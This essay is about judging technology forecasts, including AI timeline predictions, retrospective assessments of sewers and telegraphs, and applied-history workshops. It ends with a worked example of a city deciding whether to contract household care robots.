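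Luu replied that the modern reports had copied the outward signs of good forecasting without its substance. One report that Karnofsky summarised estimated when AI would transform the economy, and its answer depended heavily on how much computing a dollar would buy in future. The model gave a 34 per cent chance of transformation by 2100 if that amount stopped rising after 2025, and an 88 per cent chance if computing were unlimited and free. Luu objected that people without deep knowledge of chips had chosen the figure for future computing. Luu thought the failed futurists had made a similar mistake by trusting a growth curve they understood only superficially. Luu had less confidence in the estimate than in a plain guess, because the elaborate model hid the fact that it rested on one.

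Their disagreement is about how far good methods should move an estimate away from the historical rate. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment in terms of odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance that it will not happen:

new odds = old odds × L

L is how many times more likely the new evidence is if the vision will come true than if it will not. Suppose the historical rate is 35 per cent, so the odds are 0.54. If a careful report is four times as likely to support a vision that will come true as one that will not, L is 4 and the odds rise to 2.15, a probability of 68 per cent. If the report would have supported the vision either way, L is 1 and the probability stays at 35 per cent. Karnofsky thinks L is well above 1 for the AI reports, and Luu thinks it is close to 1.

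Surveys of researchers can produce inconsistent forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a large survey in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The review attributes this 69-year gap to economic deployment, but the questionnaire told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. One question asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and the other asked when they would do so at every occupation. Such different answers to similar questions suggest that many respondents had no settled view.

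Luu's criticism of the method was largely right, but it did not show that the forecasts predicted developments too early, because a model that depends on a guess can also predict them too late.

### Too slow and too fast

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated short-term progress in AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a forecasting contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021. Professional forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7 per cent of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50 per cent. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57.1 per cent, and the best model scored 67.5 per cent.

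A larger study followed in 2022, when 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were subject experts and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters' errors were larger. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Two AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have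 happened, which may have hurt them here because there was little precedent.

Other forecasters expected too much. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in February and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace they had forecast. By mid-2025 the best model had scored 74.5 per cent on a test of fixing real software faults, compared with the 85 per cent they had expected, while OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their figure. The 65 per cent is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75 per cent, and the group raised its main estimate to about that level after more data arrived.

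If that pace had continued, the scenario's takeover of AI research would have slipped to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Instead, the group moved its dates earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo changed his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that below 4 per cent.

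The update's forecast, now unanimous, is that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow its development. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several of its estimates extend a recent trend and give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Short-term extensions of computing trends have the best forecasting record, which supports these estimates. However, this trend is only months old, and the forecasters' own model had just failed to anticipate it. The forecasters also want companies to pause, and if companies do, nobody will be able to score the forecast, because it assumes no deliberate slowdown.

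In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists others who shortened their forecasts that month, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also devotes a section to the many sceptics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power were still in the 2030s in early 2026.

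A sceptic's forecast can be closer to that of Lifland and colleagues than its median date suggests. Someone whose median is 2040, for example, may still allow a 20 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts before 2029. If it does, a forecaster who said 20 per cent will have a worse Brier score than one who said 50, and otherwise a better one. But events with a 20 per cent chance still happen one time in five, so it would take many such forecasts, not one outcome, to show who reasoned better.

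## How governments and planners use past futures

Governments paid for studies of past futures long before anyone used them to judge AI forecasts. In the early 1970s, American officials wanted to identify the possible harms of new technologies before they spread. One method was technology assessment, a systematic study of how a new or changed technology will affect every part of society, especially its unintended, indirect or delayed effects. Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and by 1976 the National Science Foundation (NSF) had sponsored 24 large assessments.

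In 1973 the medieval historian Lynn White complained that assessors lacked "a sense of depth in time". He called this the Hudson Institute syndrome, after the think tank that Herman Kahn had helped to found. White thought it understandable, because most analysts had trained in engineering or social science and had little reason to ask how a problem had begun when their clients wanted to know what to do next.

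### Assessing an old technology as if it were new

*Retrospective technology assessment* was one way to supply historical depth. Researchers take an old technology and ask what an assessor would have asked when it was new. Because the effects have already happened, they can check which ones a careful person could have foreseen.

*A retrospective technology assessment* (Coates and Finn, 1979) examined the Atlantic telegraph cable of 1866. People at the time had already tried to predict its effects. Two months after engineers completed it, an article excerpted in The Nation's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Will Concentrate Money and Power* concluded that nobody knew what kind of life the "merchant of the future" would lead.

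In 1975 the historian Joel Tarr won an NSF grant of $86,300 to study American sewers, working with an engineer and two graduate students at Carnegie-Mellon University. *Water and Wastes* (Tarr, McCurley and colleagues, 1984) explains that they looked for the main decisions in the history of waste disposal and traced the effects of each on health, government and people's values. They began with the system that sewers replaced, in which households threw dirty water on the ground and put human waste in pits, whereas most assessors take the new technology as given.

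That system worked well enough while people used three to five gallons of water a day from wells and cisterns. Then cities began to pipe in water for drinking, fighting fires, cleaning streets and supplying factories. The country had 136 waterworks in 1860 and 598 in 1880. In Chicago, daily use per person, including industrial use, rose from 33 gallons in 1856 to 144 in 1882. Few cities built sewers at the same time, because people thought them unnecessary, unproven or too expensive.

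The advocates of piped water had not expected the flush toilet. By 1880 about a quarter of urban households had one, usually emptying into a pit. The pits overflowed, and sewage soaked into the soil and flooded cellars. Tarr and his colleagues conclude that anyone introducing a new element into a working system needs to understand how that system operates. An assessor in 1850 could have applied this advice without foreseeing the toilet, because the pits and yards handled a few gallons a day and every extra gallon that came into a house had to be disposed of.

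When the pits failed, cities built sewers that emptied into rivers. Tarr and colleagues found that the cities had forecasts of the pollution costs but tended to disregard them because towns downstream would bear most of those costs. Many engineers also believed that rivers purified themselves, which is true only under limited conditions. More accurate forecasts could have corrected that belief, but they would not have given upstream cities a reason to pay for clean water downstream.

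Tarr's team could not prove that the cities should have chosen differently. They thought that sewers, after many repairs and additions, may have been the most efficient system available. They also knew that flush toilets had caused trouble, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that this knowledge may have made the trouble look easier to foresee than it was. A fairer replay would give an assessor only documents from before 1850.

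The project was meant to inform policymakers, and by 1984 one of its graduate students, Terry Yosie, was running the Science Advisory Board of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Historical knowledge could plausibly enter government this way, though his position doesn't show that the study changed a rule or a budget.

### "Eclectic, random, intuitive"

Congress closed its assessment office in 1995, but technology assessment continued, especially in Europe. Its practitioners now often join debates about a technology while engineers are still developing it. *Eclectic, random, intuitive?* (2017) criticizes them for seldom consulting historians. When they do use the past, it says, they choose their reading eclectically and interpret it by intuition.

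The two researchers base their claim on their own observation of the field. They did not count how many assessments cite historians or compare a sample of reports, so the title gives their informed impression without measuring how common the fault is. Their explanations are still believable. Assessors are short of time, few are historians, and the easiest books to find are often popular histories or memoirs by engineers.

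The paper's most useful distinction comes from the philosopher Michael Oakeshott. The *practical past* is the stock of stories people use to explain themselves and justify what they do. The *historical past* is what people conclude from critical study of the evidence. Promoters of a new technology often rely on the practical past, as in a case the paper retells from the Dutch researcher Arie Rip. In the early 2000s, many nanotechnologists believed a simplified story about how public opposition had blocked genetically modified crops. They feared the same fate, and the resulting policy contradicted itself. It called for studies of the ethical and social side of nanotechnology, but it also treated outsiders as threatening opponents and avoided discussing the risks with them.

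As a remedy, the paper proposes that an assessor work with a historian to find out which stories the promoters, funders and regulators believe, and test those stories before the parties negotiate. It suggests starting with histories such as Gijs Mom's work for a study of electric cars and Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother* (1983) for advice on household robots. It also recommends analogies that historians have built and checked, because an assessor's own are likely to be casual.

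Nobody has tested this remedy on an ongoing dispute. The two researchers speculate that a well-informed assessor could have disrupted the nanotechnologists' story, but they admit that nobody yet knows whether using history improves an assessment. People may also hold such a story because it serves their interests. For example, a company that wants to avoid discussing risks has a reason to keep believing that such discussion ruined somebody else.

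### Paying for a track record

Some organisations that fund long-term work have asked the narrower question of how far to trust the forecasts they receive. One was the US Department of Defense, for which Fye and colleagues did their analysis. It is unclear from the published findings whether the department changed any spending because of them.

Its research directorate also helped sponsor the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), in which a committee of scientists and engineers argued that accuracy is desirable in a forecast but not essential. A forecast succeeds if the decisions people base on it turn out better than they would have without it. This standard suits defence planners, who may gain a great deal from preparing for a weapon that never appears, but it is extremely hard to apply. The committee noted that only a historical perspective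 can show whether a decision was good. Even in hindsight, though, evaluators can see only what followed the decision that was made, so to measure the forecast's value they would also have to estimate what would have happened without it.

Open Philanthropy hired the same researchers for Mullins's study. They registered their plan publicly before they began, which makes it harder for a researcher to adjust the method until it gives a welcome answer. Muehlhauser thought the result taught little and recommended the spreadsheet mainly as a collection that others could score differently. He had considered scoring old forecasts himself but decided the answer wasn't worth the effort.

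Open Philanthropy responded mainly by continuing to make forecasts with probabilities about its own grants, to build a record of its staff's accuracy on the kind of question it faces. Many of those staff had spent several hours training to match their confidence to their results, which few of the old forecasters had done. In 2022 the organisation reported on more than 700 forecasts that had come due, which were somewhat more accurate than answering "50 per cent" every time. Most had short horizons, so they are weak evidence about forecasts made decades ahead, but they come from the people whose judgement the organisation uses.

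### Applied history in 2026

*Applied history* is the use of historical evidence and methods on present problems. Officials use history constantly, whether or not a historian is present. In January 2026, two working papers from Queen's University Belfast set out how economic historians could improve that use. One of them, *Histories That Matter* (Colvin and Fourie, 2026), recommends starting from a current problem and working back to several comparable cases. The user should list similarities and differences, name the mechanism that is supposed to carry over, consider rival analogies and be open about uncertainty. The paper gives the 2008 financial crisis as an example. Comparing it with the Great Depression probably helped officials act boldly to save banks, but it could also hide differences between the two crises.

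Colvin, Dorman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Applied Economic History as Practical Historicism* that history should support *structured judgement* rather than supply lessons or predictions. Structured judgement means weighing models, past cases and knowledge of institutions together, stating the trade-offs, and showing where values enter an apparently technical analysis.

Several groups of young economists in the Northern Ireland civil service took part in a workshop in 2024 and 2025 about the DeLorean Motor Company, which built a sports car near Belfast with government money. The first round is set in 1978. Unemployment in Northern Ireland is about twice the British average, political violence discourages investors, and the company promises a large factory. Teams play the Northern Ireland Office, the Treasury and the Department of Industry, each with different information and aims. Halfway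 through, they receive a consultants' report and have little time to read it, as officials did in 1978.

The second round is set in 1981, when the government has changed and the company is in trouble. The teams have to decide whether past spending is a reason to spend more. In the last round they compare their earlier and later positions and discuss which constraints were real and which they had only assumed. The real company made about 9,000 cars and collapsed in 1982.

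Before the workshop, most participants saw old cases as lessons in avoiding mistakes. Afterwards, 83 per cent said they were likely to consider historical cases in their future work, and 59 per cent felt moderately or very confident about constructing a counterfactual. People who have just enjoyed a workshop may overstate both their intentions and their confidence. A more informative survey would ask, a year later, how many had used a historical case and whether a colleague could find fault with it. A course built on one notorious failure may also teach economists to refuse projects, so adding an example of a subsidy that worked would be sensible.

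The second Belfast example is a series of seminars for the British Treasury, run through the network History & Policy. Historians present the long history of a recurring problem, such as inflation or industrial strategy, and officials discuss it. Colvin and colleagues concede that such meetings can rarely be shown to have influenced a particular decision. The Treasury's earlier attempt, a Historical Section set up in 1965, wrote internal histories for more than a decade, and many officials treated them as a burden. Colvin and Fourie conclude that putting historians inside a ministry doesn't guarantee that anyone will use their work, and they think outside networks do better because they respond to questions officials are already asking.

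The Belfast approach deliberately avoids prediction, which protects it from overconfidence. But people who control budgets also need to know how likely a project is to work, and structured judgement without odds can leave them without a clear answer. Scored track records can provide an initial estimate, and seminar participants can then judge whether it applies to the project.

Historians explain events by three kinds of cause: slow structural forces, people's choices, and chance. In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, the historian Nils Gilman (2026) proposes that planners apply the same three to the future. They would first assess the structural forces and then write scenarios in which different choices and accidents act on them. He calls this *structured anticipation*.

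Gilman's example of chance is the arrival of a new coronavirus just before an American presidential election and just as vaccine makers had a much faster method ready. His cautionary example is American social scientists of the 1950s and 1960s, who expected poor countries to follow the West's path because they thought structure alone had produced it. He adds that a scenario has to seem plausible to be useful, even though the real future may not seem plausible. He gives no rule for how much weight each kind of cause deserves, and historians disagree about this even when they know the outcome.

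Michael Shanks complains that futures studies neglects the past, and this leads him further from prediction. In *The Janus Operation* he argues that foresight has to begin with hindsight, and that an organisation's richest resource for design is its own past, meaning its buildings, objects, habits and accumulated skill. He compares these to an archaeological deposit that somebody should read before rebuilding on the site. He wants people to rehearse possible futures with prototypes and performances, and to be suspicious of anyone who claims to be certain about the future. The essay describes museum exhibitions of speculative design that he wrote for between 2012 and 2016, but no case in which the approach changed a plan. Its practical value is as a reminder to look at what is already there, as Tarr's team did with the pits.

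### A worked example: robots for home care

Suppose a city pays carers to visit older people at home. A company offers to have household robots take over cleaning, laundry and fetching by 2031, under a long contract at a fixed price of $10 million. The offer has some basis, since in October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid household robot, with remote operators to guide it through jobs it had not learned.

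The city's planner first chooses the archive. Before reading anything, she writes down which predictions she will count. Each must say that robots would do housework by a given date, no later than 2015, and must have been made at least five years before that date. She will collect them from all issues of one popular magazine and one engineering journal, and from every report on robots by two named governments. She leaves novels out of the count but keeps them, along with the advertisements, as evidence of what people assumed about homes and who would be working in them.

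Next the planner scores the claims, though some are too vague to score. RAND's 1964 panel expected automation by 2000 to have advanced from "many menial robot services" to "high-IQ machines", but there is no agreed number of services that counts as "many". Other claims are easy to score. In a 2007 essay on home robots, Bill Gates reported that South Korea's information ministry hoped to have a robot in every home by 2013, which did not happen under any interpretation. The planner records separately whether a machine existed and whether a tenth of households used one every week. Otherwise, robot vacuum cleaners, which have been on sale since the early 2000s, would make a forecast of a general household servant look fulfilled.

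Suppose a planner finds 40 usable forecasts. Six came true on time, eight more came true within the following ten years, and the other 26 had still not come true by then. The success rate is 15 per cent by the promised date and 35 per cent ten years later. She reports both figures instead of an average delay. The advice to hedge on dates comes from the same pattern in the large samples, where forecasts that never came true outnumbered those that came true slightly late.

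She then sorts the 26 failures by cause. The EU institute's six reasons for error can prompt ideas, but she learns more by asking whether each robot would have succeeded if it had cost nothing. Most would still have failed, because until recently robots could not recognise and handle the objects in an untidy room. A few had other problems. When the anthropologist James Wright studied a Japanese care home that was trying out robots, he found that staff had to move, clean and supervise them. The staff soon stopped using a machine for lifting residents. Cowan had found something similar in American housework, where appliances made each job lighter but did not shorten mothers' hours, partly because standards rose and other people stopped helping.

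The planner also lists similarities and differences between household robots and the personal computers of the 1970s, a comparison Gates had made, and asks a sceptical colleague to help. Like those computers, household robots are expensive machines with enthusiastic early buyers. But a robot that fails beside a frail person may injure them, which is more serious than a computer losing a document. AI has improved enormously since most of the old forecasts failed, which removes part of the obstacle, but it does little for motors, hands or batteries. Albright's panel and the US Army scientists both found forecasts of computing more accurate than forecasts of physical machines, so the planner makes a more cautious estimate of what the robot will lift than of what its software will recognise.

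She can follow costs in the same divided way. The price of the robot matters less than the price of an hour's useful work:

cost per hour = price / (useful hours a day × 365 × years of service)

A 20,000-dollar robot that lasts four years and does two useful hours a day costs about 7 dollars an hour before repairs and remote operators. If it does only ten useful minutes a day, it costs about 82 dollars an hour, more than twice what American agencies usually charge for a carer. Planners therefore have to watch how people use the robots as well as the price. Past forecasters were worst at predicting this kind of thing, since Arb's three writers were right about technology on its own more often than about its effects on people.

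Now she can set a budget. Say that a robot service that works from the start would be worth 25 million dollars to the city. The alternative is a two-year trial in 100 homes for one million, followed by the full contract only if the trial succeeds. Starting later would reduce the benefit to 20 million. If p is the chance that the robots work, the expected gain in millions is

signing now: 25p − 10

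trial first: p(20 − 10) − 1

| Chance that the robots work | Sign now | Trial first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 15% | −6.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 35% | −1.25 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 6 | 0 |

The trial is the best choice whenever p is between 10 and 60 per cent. The planner's two success rates, 15 and 35 per cent, both fall in that range, so she does not need to decide which is right. The most practical use of a rough track record is to show that a decision would be the same across all reasonable probabilities, even when the exact one is unknown.

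She can also use the arithmetic to work out what the company would have to prove. By Bayes' rule, moving from 35 per cent to 60 takes evidence nearly three times as likely to appear if the robots will work as if they won't. A polished demonstration is likely either way, so it should hardly change her mind. A month of unassisted work in twenty ordinary flats might be strong enough. The calculation assumes that the trial gives the right answer, but people may use a free robot for its novelty, or the company may send its best engineers. She can reduce the first risk by charging households a small fee and ignoring the first three months.

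The city keeps its carers in the meantime. Shanks's advice to read the site applies to them because they know which flats have steps, narrow doors or a dog, and which clients value the visit more than the cleaning. The contract gives the city an option to expand at an agreed price and the right to end it. Gilman's three causes help the city decide when to review the contract. The number of older residents changes slowly, so a review every few years is enough, but a new safety law or a serious accident should trigger one at once.

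Finally, the planner writes a forecast that somebody can score: "There is a 30 per cent probability that, by 31 December 2028, at least 50 of the 100 trial households will have used the robot for two of five listed jobs in each of the previous twelve weeks, without a remote operator." She names the person who will decide whether the forecast came true and files it with the contract, so that her successor will know what she expected. RAND's panel left no such record, so its "menial robot services" cannot be scored sixty years later.

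### Choosing the history that suits

An official can use any of these steps to reach a conclusion already chosen. Colvin and Fourie acknowledge that policymakers pick historical examples to justify decisions they have made, and that historians are tempted to supply them with tidy stories. The planner in our example could make the robots look promising by starting her archive in 2016, when forecasters knew more about machine learning, or by comparing robots with smartphones, and she could make them look unpromising by including a decade of cartoons.

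Writing the rule first and publishing it makes this harder, and so does asking an opponent to choose one of the analogies. The National Research Council recommends a stricter procedure that Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong devised. An administrator describes the present problem, with advice from neutral people or from people with opposite biases, and lists the possible outcomes. At least five experts then each describe as many past cases as they can think of. Once they have finished, they rate how similar each case is to the present problem and match its result to one of the listed outcomes. The administrator turns the ratings into a forecast by a rule fixed beforehand, such as adopting the outcome of the highest-rated case. Nobody can then drop a case because they dislike its result, though an expert can still give it a low rating.

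No procedure can make officials want to use an unwelcome result. The cities in Tarr's study ignored forecasts of pollution because the harm fell on others. A mayor who wants to open a robot service before an election faces a similar temptation, since a successor will have to deal with the consequences if it fails.

### Whether it improves decisions

There is very little evidence that studying past futures leads to better decisions. Colvin and colleagues say they aim only for more reflective policymaking and do not claim better policy outcomes. The French defence ministry has not shown which plans its commissioned fiction changed, and Open Philanthropy's study mostly persuaded it to collect different data. But few people have looked for an effect with a method that could have found one, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the practice is useless.

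The most encouraging result comes from a 2007 study in which Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended, with the parties' identities disguised. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, and those using structured analogies were right 46 per cent. The study covered conflicts rather than technologies, and planners may ignore even a better forecast, but it did compare disciplined use of history with unaided judgement on questions with known answers.

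A government could run a similar test on its own staff. Suppose it wanted to detect an improvement as large as Green and Armstrong's. If d is the difference between the two success rates and p is their average, a common rule of thumb for the number of independent forecasts needed in each group is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

Detecting a difference between rates of 32 and 46 per cent would take about 190 forecasts from trained officials and 190 from untrained ones. A workshop for a few dozen economists cannot show such a gain if each makes one forecast, and twenty forecasts about the same economy would not be independent. Waiting ten years for answers would make the test harder still, because staff would have moved on. A quicker test would use the forecasts departments already make of the cost and opening date of each project they fund, since many of these come due within two or three years.
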